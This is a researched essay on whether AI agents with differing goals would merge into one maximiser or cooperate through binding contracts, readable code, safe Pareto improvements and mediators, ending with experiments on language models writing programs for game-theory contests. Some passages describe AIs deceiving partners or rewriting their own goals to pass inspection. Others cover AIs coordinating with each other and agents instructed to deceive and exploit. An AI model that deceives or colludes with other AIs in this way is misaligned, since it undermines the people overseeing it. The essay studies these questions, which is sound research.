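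A and B would need to cover both spring and autumn in one agreement, and the couple would need to decide in advance what to do in every city it might have to choose between. If the members don't know which choices they will face, they have to agree on how likely each is. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* notes that a decision procedure can be efficient for every set of options without maximizing any single weighted sum. But if it is efficient on average over the sets that might come up, judged by one set of probabilities, it maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights.

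If the members' beliefs differ, one binding agreement can still be efficient, but it will generally give each member more weight in the outcomes that member thought more likely than the others did. The agreement then looks like the work of one actor only if that actor's concern for each member may depend on what happens. The date of the agreement also matters because, as *A fungibility theorem* acknowledges, a policy that looks better for everyone by today's beliefs may not have looked better by yesterday's.

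Without such an agreement, efficiency guarantees only that each deal is optimal under some set of weights, and the weights may differ from deal to deal. Signing one agreement fixes the weights, but they will permanently reflect each side's bargaining position on the day of signing. If A signs while it has a good outside offer, it may keep three times B's weight long after the offer has expired. B therefore has a reason to wait until its position improves, and may not be willing to sign at all.

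## Would agents with different goals choose to merge into one?

A group that signs one binding agreement about all its future decisions has merged, because its members have handed those decisions to one agent or policy that serves them all. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AI systems might merge far more readily than companies do.

Two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but managers and employees pursue their own interests, so someone always has to watch them. Two AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it everything they own. They would need to check that it had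 the agreed goal only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI.

Less than two months later, Dai published two counterexamples in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In one, an AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and a second AI wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product makes up at least 60 percent of the universe, and 0 otherwise. They have a reason to cooperate, because a war might ruin both and an equal split would give both a utility of 0. But an AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. One reader replied that they could first toss a coin that both trust, then build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal.

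In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and a guess costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI would guess if it were alone, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from guessing. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 from a guess, and leave the safe alone. The two AIs could agree on a policy of trying both combinations, but an expected-utility maximiser with their average beliefs would not choose it.

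### A committee with vetoes

Dai asked whether agents would build a maximiser. The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a group can do well without being a maximiser.

Several theorems imply that a system must either maximise a utility function or risk wasting resources. Someone who preferred pepperoni pizza to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy, and anchovy to pepperoni might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the same pizza and less money. But a committee of two might change its pizza only if both members agree. If one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever of those two pizzas it has. Nobody can take its money through a cycle of swaps, because it never accepts a change that leaves a member worse off.

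The committee has incomplete preferences. If it considered the two pizzas equally good, a small bonus would make it switch. But when the committee already has a pepperoni pizza, the member who likes pepperoni vetoes a switch to mushroom, even with extra mushrooms. Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where the trades the market accepts depend on who holds the wealth. Suppose a market contains 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. Alice values a 1 percent increase in her peppers as much as a 2 percent increase in her mushrooms, and Bob's tastes are the reverse. If Alice owns nearly everything, 300 peppers are worth as much to her as 400 mushrooms, so the market will sell a mushroom for one pepper. If Bob owns nearly everything, 200 mushrooms are worth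 as much to him as 600 peppers, so the market won't sell a mushroom for less than three peppers. An outsider who knew only the market's total holdings could not predict which trades it would accept.

### Passing up sure gains

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed, and in 2023 published a stylised version of their debate. He first replied that a market's preferences might depend on who owns each pepper and mushroom, not just on the totals. The market could then consistently treat a trade by Alice differently from the same trade by Bob.

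Wentworth answered that such a market would still miss opportunities. Suppose someone offers it two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice refuses the trade that costs her a pepper, and Bob refuses the one that costs him two mushrooms. But if they accepted both, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. Soares proposes that they accept both trades and that Alice then give Bob a pepper, so that each gains one. Competent traders who want peppers would make a deal like this rather than veto both trades.

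This requires a payment outside the market, at a price other than the market's. Soares expects competent agents to fight to establish ways to make such payments, and thinks they could often manage without them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the market will get one of two equally likely offers: either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. If each vetoes any loss, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost half a million dollars without any payment between them.

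Wentworth said that this had changed his view somewhat, but pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus, which also compete for energy, will not start making side payments. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. So by the end, they disagreed more about what highly capable agents would do than about how markets behave today.

Soares also conceded that the members' utility functions don't determine how the group should divide its gains, because the units of utility are arbitrary, so the members need some shared idea of what is fair. They also have to keep their word. When the offer that favours Bob arrives, Alice has to give up a dollar and get nothing in return, and the agreement is her only reason to do it.

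### The pizza contract

Wentworth came to accept Soares's argument and worked it out with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, the two of them must share a pizza and have the following utilities.

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get three chances to exchange their pizza for another with a random topping, and either can veto an exchange. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

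No utility function describes the pair's choices. The pair has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If this were because the toppings were equally good, mushroom and pepperoni would be equally good too, but the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises in return not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

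This contract could be unfair if one promise applied much more often than the other. If offers of pepperoni were common and offers of anchovy rare, David would often lose an anchovy pizza and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize, at signing, which promises take effect. They set the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy is the same as without the contract. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both prefer.

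Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If both promises take effect, they end up with anchovy slightly less often than before. To keep the chance of anchovy the same, John's promise should always take effect and David's should take effect seven times out of nine.

| | No contract | Both promises | David's promise 7 times in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
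| Chance of cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chance of mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Chance of anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Chance of pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Chance of sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's average utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's average utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

If David's promise doesn't take effect, the pair still won't switch between anchovy and pepperoni in either direction. But it now prefers both to mushroom, so a utility function can describe its choices by giving anchovy and pepperoni the same value. The pair therefore becomes a maximiser whether or not the promise takes effect.

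Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a group has incomplete preferences that no utility function fits, its members can gain by signing a similar contract. The members should therefore keep signing contracts until the group has a utility function, unless there is what Wentworth and Lorell call "some kind of bargaining breakdown". Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if these economists are right, traders are missing gains, and someone could earn money by designing contracts that capture them.

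Agents may not collect such gains even where they exist. John and David each gain about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 4, which might not justify the effort of drafting the contract. They also have only five toppings to consider, whereas a market's members would need to agree about trades that nobody has thought of yet.

Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and list several problems with it. John and David are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. While trading, they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one. This could describe a system whose preferences have already been shaped, by a designer or by evolution, to take the future into account. If the members are far-sighted throughout, the value of each pizza depends on what they expect to exchange it for. When plenty of vegetarians are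 offering sausage for mushroom, even people who dislike mushroom should want some. These values change as time runs out or the members learn something new, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

Differing beliefs cause another problem. If David expects many more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no probabilities that both consider fair. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. But an efficient agreement between people with different beliefs generally shifts weight towards whoever predicted better, as the robot with the cake shows, so it may not produce a maximiser with fixed weights.

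### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would be willing to be shut down, and the pizza argument threatened that proposal. Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, which is to veto any offer that some member considers worse than the current pizza.

Agents could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. They look at where each available sequence of trades would lead, and rule out any sequence if another would be better by some of their utility functions and no worse by the rest. Then they choose arbitrarily among those that remain. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know they can exchange it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping mushroom is worse for both than ending with pepperoni, so they accept anchovy. They may then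 keep it or exchange it. They no longer miss a sure gain, but they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Short-sighted agents can't follow this rule, but Thornley doubts this would pressure them to change. An agent that didn't know pepperoni was coming next missed it only in the sense that someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket missed the jackpot. A far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but that is weaker than the conclusion that capable agents would complete their own.

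Even a designer may not gain by merging agents with different goals into one. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B. In half of cases, choosing B would lead to an offer of something better than A, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of something better than B. Whether the agent always chooses A, always chooses B or picks at random, it misses a sure gain half the time. If B were the choice that led to the better offer in 60 percent of cases, an agent that always chose B would still miss the gain in the other 40 percent, and only foresight would let it avoid missing any.

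*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this defence. It proposes a rule for making a series of choices and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

One reply to Thornley is that an agent following the Caprice Rule adds a preference each time it makes an arbitrary choice, so its preferences eventually become complete. Another is that an agent with gaps in its preferences is very close to a maximiser, because it lacks only a way to break ties. Neither reply is conclusive, since the rule lets an agent choose anchovy over pepperoni one day and pepperoni over anchovy the next, if the two choices are unconnected. An outsider would want to know whether the agent's actual choices come to fit a complete ranking, whatever preferences its designers wrote down.

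Whether a group acts like a single maximiser depends largely on how far ahead it plans. If its members share the same beliefs and apply Thornley's rule once to every possible policy for the whole future, including randomised ones, only Pareto-optimal policies remain. The group can choose the weights on its members' goals arbitrarily, but it then acts like a single maximiser. If it plans only a few trades ahead and starts again each time, it can avoid obvious waste in every sequence of trades while using different weights in each. Thornley's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that agents must complete their preferences to avoid sure losses in the trades they can foresee. It is weaker against the claim that a group will act like a single maximiser if it can commit to one plan for the whole future.

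### Reasons to break a merger

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* imagines John and David slowly dying on a desert island. A boat may come, but it can save only one of them. Neither would agree to guarantee the other the place. Both might prefer a coin toss to a fight, but the loser would then have nothing to lose by fighting. The commenter expects that they would fail to agree and one would kill the other.

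In 2025, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, used similar problems to argue against mergers into a single maximiser. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. A merged agent that gives one person's utility more weight will give that person all the cake. If it weights their utilities equally, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest outside incentive could make it take everything from one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility function the new agent gets, but the loser would then gain nothing by keeping the agreement.

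One reply was that someone who values every slice equally should accept this. Suppose the two agents' combined resources can make 12 cakes for whichever agent is easier to supply, but only 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. If each uses half the resources, each gets either 6 cakes or 5, an average of 5.5. If the merged agent gives everything to the one that is easier to supply, each gets either 12 cakes or none, an average of 6. Both should agree to merge before they know which one that is.

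Ngo answered that this arrangement would reward deception, because Alice and Bob could each gain by misstating how hard it is to supply them. Whoever learned that they would get no more cake would want to leave. Outsiders could also manipulate the arrangement. A friend of Alice's could, for example, offer the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice got to eat them, which would draw Bob's resources towards her. These problems go away if the parties can verify every claim and enforce every promise, but then the argument for merging depends on those abilities.

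Ngo proposes "coalitional agency" as an alternative to creating an agent with one utility function. The members agree on a decision procedure that gives each of them a reason to follow it honestly. They might each take charge of certain decisions, vote, or have one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. A procedure can also handle problems that nobody foresaw. Ngo suggests that the coalition could use prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle its values, but calls this work vague and tentative.

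Such procedures can be very inefficient. Suppose A divides the 10 hours on the machine and the 10 units of storage into two piles, and B chooses one. If A values the piles equally, both are sure of getting at least 20. But if A knows nothing about B's preferences, A might put half of each good in each pile, and they would get 20 each when they could have had 30 each. If A does know B's preferences, A can design the piles so that A gets about 33 and B only 20. This is efficient, but it gives B a reason to hide those preferences next time.

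### Building a successor together

Vladimir Slepnev replied to Ngo that two AIs would surely want a merger that reaches the Pareto frontier, because both would prefer such a merger to one that fell short. The mergers that reach it are those that produce an expected-utility maximiser. He added that if the part of the frontier they want is a straight line, the AIs may have to toss a coin to decide which maximiser to create.

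This holds if the AIs have the same beliefs and can commit to a policy for the whole future. Ngo responded that they can choose only among the mergers they can build. For example, a married couple would make more consistent decisions if one spouse decided everything and took full account of the other's wishes. But the other spouse would be unwise to agree, because nothing would make the one in charge keep taking those wishes into account. Both may prefer to keep some power, even though this sometimes leads to worse decisions.

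Dai thought AIs could get around this with a method Tim Freeman had proposed years earlier. One AI agrees to let a new machine replace it, and both AIs watch the machine being built. The old AI then shuts down and hands over its resources to the new machine. The other AI now knows what code its partner runs, without having to trust the old AI's claims about itself.

Ngo objected that knowing an AI's code helps only if others can read the AI's goals in it. Watching the construction of a neural network that nobody can interpret reveals little about its goals. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* (2023) raises the same doubt, comparing AIs that read each other's code to people who try to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai answers such doubts by arguing that an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with explicit goals, which are harder for others to manipulate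 and make cooperation easier. AIs without explicit goals might also jointly build successors whose values are a compromise, much as parents do when they raise children.

Even if agents can inspect each other's goals, an agent may have adopted a goal just to get a better deal. Ngo imagined an AI that says it needs more cake because it gets very angry without it. This may be a lie, but if the AI expected to gain enough, it could rewrite itself so that it did get angry, and then it would pass any inspection. Dai suggested that the other side bargain over the AI's original goals instead, which it could work out from records of how developers trained the AI. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, because an AI that is better at detecting deception will usually face an opponent that is better at deceiving.

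If simple, explicit goals make it easier to merge, agents might also simplify their goals to join. Dai worries that humans, or AIs that share human values, would feel pressure to adopt a precise utility function before they understood what it should contain. If they refused, they might lose to a coalition of agents that could merge more easily. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have an advantage, because its partners could easily check what they were agreeing to.

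Ngo sees something similar in human history. Companies can merge partly because they reduce their aims to shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite countries because they treated a country's interests as those of its ruler. If a small council were to control advanced AI, a dictator might agree to this in return for a seat more readily than a democracy that didn't trust its own leader with so much power. But Ngo thinks agents could resist the pressure to simplify their goals. Few want to give up most of what they care about, and all of them could agree not to compete in this way, although that agreement would also need to be enforced.

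### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to cooperate even if their goals differ. The engineer Eric Drexler denies that unified action is inevitable among AI systems with different goals and tasks. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky hedges his claim and Drexler's position is compatible with some systems acting as one. The likelihood of a merger depends on how well agents can enforce contracts and know each other's goals, and on how easily they can bargain.

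The difficulty of enforcing agreements seems to be the most important obstacle. When Slepnev suggested that people fail to cooperate mainly because they can't agree how to divide the gains, Dai pointed to large companies. Everyone there might gain from an agreement to stop shirking and playing office politics, but nobody can enforce one. Dai also gives an example of two countries that could find a fair alternative to war but couldn't enforce it. Both believe that country A would conquer country B nine times out of ten, and fighting would cost each a trillion dollars. They could save this money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the outcome. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, so B's chance of surviving would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

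Building a successor together would reduce this problem, because the parties would have to enforce the agreement only until they had handed over their resources. But it may not remove the problem. In Dai's original proposal, minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal while a trusted third party checked that they did. If every group merged in this way until only two remained, those two would have no third party to trust.

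If agents can enforce agreements but can't verify each other's goals, they may still merge, though into something more like Ngo's coalition than Dai's maximiser. They would keep votes, vetoes and separate responsibilities to protect themselves against lies, and accept the resulting losses. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on hidden values suggests that smarter agents still couldn't avoid all of these losses unless they could also find out what each side was hiding.

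Bargaining can remain difficult even when neither of these problems exists. In the pizza example, John does better if both promises always take effect, while David prefers the contract that lets chance decide. Both contracts are on the Pareto frontier, so they can't choose between them just by avoiding waste. A poor choice does them little harm because there will be other pizzas. Agents that merge permanently stake everything they will ever own on one negotiation, so each has more reason to hold out for better terms, or to keep trading without merging until it knows its partner better.

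## What changes if agents can bind themselves and inspect each other?

Binding promises would let rational agents reach some good deals they would otherwise miss. For example, a state that will be stronger next year could avoid a war by binding itself now to a split that its rival can accept. But intelligence alone doesn't enable agents to make binding promises, so brilliant negotiators who can't enforce a contract may do worse than mediocre ones who can go to court.

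The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting brings each player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two rational players who play only once therefore defect and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Cleverer players would also defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that even highly capable agents can fail to cooperate when their incentives are perverse.

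### Programs that read each other

Suppose that each player instead submits a computer program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In one such equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 2.

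This works because each player has committed to a choice it can't change, and the other player's program can check that commitment. But the equilibrium is fragile. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs count as different, so two people who wanted to cooperate but wrote their programs separately would almost certainly end up defecting.

In 2014, a group that included Christiano and Yudkowsky described a more robust program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about what the other will do. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. When a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement itself.

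If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This implication can itself be proved from the two programs' source code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate. The programs find it and cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Neither will cooperate with a program that defects, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

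Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the argument still holds when programs check only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

A program can also predict what another will do by running it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other endlessly. If it is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates without running a simulation. Every program above it copies this, so both players cooperate.

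A player facing this program does best by always cooperating, which earns an average of 3. A player who cooperates half the time averages 2.55. The program cooperates only 5 percent of the time with a player who always defects, and that player averages 2.1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, but the program gets the same result in a game played only once.

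### Almost any deal can be an equilibrium

The same tools can sustain much worse outcomes than mutual cooperation. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two players who can make their commitments conditional on each other's. It shows that any outcome the players could reach together, using coin tosses if necessary, is an equilibrium for some pair of commitments, as long as it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

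In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 2 by defecting. The equilibria therefore include (3, 3) and (3.5, 2), which the players reach by tossing a coin between (3, 3) and (4, 1). They also include wasteful outcomes such as (2.5, 2.5), which results when both programs use a shared coin toss to decide whether both cooperate or both defect, and each always defects against a program with different code. Both players would prefer to cooperate every time, but a player who switched programs alone would get at most 2.

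The agents who share a machine and a storeroom would be in the same position. If each owns half of everything, conditional commitments could support any deal on the frontier from about (33, 20) to (20, 33), but also the even split at (20, 20). A single pair of programs could also cover all their future decisions, which a group must do to act like one expected-utility maximiser. But the theorem doesn't specify which programs to choose, and A and B want different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that players may be unable to agree on a deal unless they first agree on what would happen without one.

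Programs can fail to reach a deal that benefits both owners even if they read each other's code perfectly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting, which takes place only if both name the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. A flexible program names its owner's favourite slot unless the other program always names a different one, in which case it names that slot too. If each owner expects the other to submit a flexible program, each does best to submit a stubborn one, which always names its owner's favourite. The two stubborn programs then name different slots, and the meeting doesn't take place.

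Inspecting commitments can even make this problem worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive. The center's research agenda points out that if verification takes time, two AIs may still lock in incompatible demands, as in a commitment race.

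### Revealing secrets on conditions

Conditional commitments can also help with private information, which prevents some worthwhile trades between buyers and sellers in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model. In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied agents that can prove their private information and commit to revealing it only if the other agent's program will use it in an agreed way. They found conditions under which fully efficient outcomes are equilibria without a mediator.

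The seller with a cost of 0.4 and the buyer with a value of 0.6 failed to trade. If the buyer revealed the value, the seller could demand 0.59. But if the buyer's program reveals it only to a program that is bound to trade halfway between the cost and the value, they trade at 0.5 and each gains 0.1. A buyer with a value of 0.9 would like to claim a value of 0.6 but can't prove it, and the seller's program can refuse to trade with anyone who proves nothing.

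Proof could also have prevented the war in which A didn't know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 40. If the cost is 10, B can prove it, and A demands slightly less than 70 of the territory's 100. If B proves nothing, A infers that the cost is 40 and demands nearly everything. B accepts in both cases. A gets about 85 on average, compared with the 75 it could expect from demanding everything and risking war. If B fears that the evidence would expose a military secret, B could withhold the evidence until A's program was bound to make peace.

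The hidden fact must be verifiable, and so must what the other side will do once it learns that fact. If both are, the losses that come purely from hidden values can disappear. The parties still have to choose among the efficient deals, and the buyer would rather bind the seller to a price of 0.45.

### Making conflict cheaper

Agents that can't agree how to divide something may still agree to make their disagreements less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, who can demand the desert or give way. Each commission will back its decision with an army, because an unarmed country would lose the desert to an armed one. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

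The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can change the instructions. They tell the commissions to send only their leaders, without armies, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. They might do this by paying the commissions according to the middle column of the table below.

| | Countries' payoffs with armies | Commissions' payoffs without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
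|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should make the same decisions. But when both demand the desert, the countries now get 1 each instead of going to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves neither country worse off, however the commissions would have played. Each parliament's instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Otherwise, a country could gain 5 by sending its army against an unarmed rival, which would get −5.

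If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, there would be a war one time in 16. Each country would average 0.75 under the old instructions and 1 under the new ones. But the countries can see that the new instructions are better without knowing these odds. By contrast, they might never agree to toss a coin for the desert, because each might expect its own commission to make the other back down.

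The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. The second assumption is open to doubt, since people often use labels to coordinate. These improvements can also be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes much easier if the delegates can make symbolic choices that a jointly agreed lottery then turns into real actions.

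Later work extends the idea. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments others can check afterwards, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare sets of rules without predicting which equilibrium people will play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments, including payments to outsiders. In one of their examples, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each loses 9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Their payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash.

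Instead of driving at each other, the drivers could write down their choices and then pay each other so that each ends up with the usual payoff. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, so they pay an outsider 24 between them. The outsider buys the right to this money beforehand. If each driver dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds. Selling it for that price raises the drivers' combined average from 5⅓ to 6, the maximum possible. The drivers have as much reason as before to avoid a clash, but what they lose in one now goes to the outsider instead of being destroyed.

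This works only if the outsider can't influence the drivers, and if the drivers make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise the drivers could raise the price by promising to be reckless.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players combine symbolic choices with payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But most kinds of improvement come in several versions that favour different players, and payments tended to make it harder to agree on one.

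DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer to this new bargaining problem. In their scheme, each program starts with a default plan. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program names a set of better outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in the overlap. Otherwise they carry out their defaults.

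An owner has little reason to leave a modest fallback out of the set, since it matters only when the alternative is worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough fallbacks to guarantee that both players get no less than their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. For each AI assistant, that payoff is 1, so they meet in slot 3 instead of not meeting at all.

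The result falls short of the Pareto frontier, because tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each owner an average of 2. In general, the players may do no better than the guarantee, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly. When two players divide a dollar, an efficient outcome can leave either of them with nothing, so the guarantee only rules out results that are worse for a player than getting nothing.

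The players must also know each other's payoffs, read each other's code exactly, and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. This last condition may fail if safe improvements change what players demand. A country that knows a war will only be simulated might choose a more aggressive commission, just as insured drivers might take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if they can verify that doing so won't lead the other side to demand more. To verify this, they must know what the other side would have done in a situation that never arose. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements anyway, but worries that hasty commitments by AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements first.

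### Mediators

Agents that can't read each other's code might let a mediator act for them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes an optional mediator. Each agent states what it would do on its own and whether it wants to delegate. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator chooses their actions to maximise their total utility, without giving any of them less than it would have got if nobody had delegated.

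In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can tell a mediator that they would defect, then delegate their moves to it. The mediator cooperates for both, and each gets a payoff of 3. If one player withdraws and defects, the mediator defects for the other player, as requested, so the player who withdrew gets 2. In simulations, this mediator produced more total utility than one that punished players for not delegating, partly because some learning agents avoided the punishing mediator.

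Mediation can also start before any agents meet, when people choose which AI agents will represent them. Madmon and Tennenholtz study this stage in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their example, two parties to a contract each choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also buy a tool for checking market prices. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second party buys the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, which would give the first party 3.91 and the second 4.23.

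If a platform banned the tool, both parties would still choose cheap models, but the first would get 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party would be slightly worse off, so the ban wouldn't be a Pareto improvement unless the first party compensated the second.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their approach to records of bargaining between 13 language models. They calculate that limiting both sides to a selection of Google's Gemini models would raise the total payoff in equilibrium by about 11 percent. Recommending particular pairs of models, and rewarding people who followed the advice, would raise it by about 30 percent. These figures assume that people choose their models as game theory predicts, since they did not test the mediators on real users.

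### Language models as programmers

Until recently, almost all work on program equilibrium was theoretical. In one of the few experiments, transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning didn't settle on cooperation. Large language models can now write programs for these games and read their opponents' programs, which makes new tests possible.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models read code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 percent of the strategies when their comments and descriptive class names were removed. It still answered correctly for 84 percent after a program replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse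 on strategies that involved chance.

Mistakes at this rate need not destroy cooperation. Suppose two programs in the one-shot dilemma each cooperate with programs they judge to be cooperative, and each misjudges the other 12 percent of the time. Each earns 2.88 on average. A program that always defects and is misjudged equally often averages 2.24. To beat 2.88, it would have to fool the other program more than 44 percent of the time. An opponent that wrote its code to mislead might manage that, but the test took its strategies from a research library and did not include such opponents.

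In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other. Each pair met ten times, and at each meeting their programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive when it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

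The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but didn't do much better than those opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first meeting and relied increasingly on the history of play afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and more like tit for tat. Since tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading code, the experiment doesn't show that transparency made the agents cooperate. Testing that would require one-shot games or a comparison with agents that couldn't see each other's programs.

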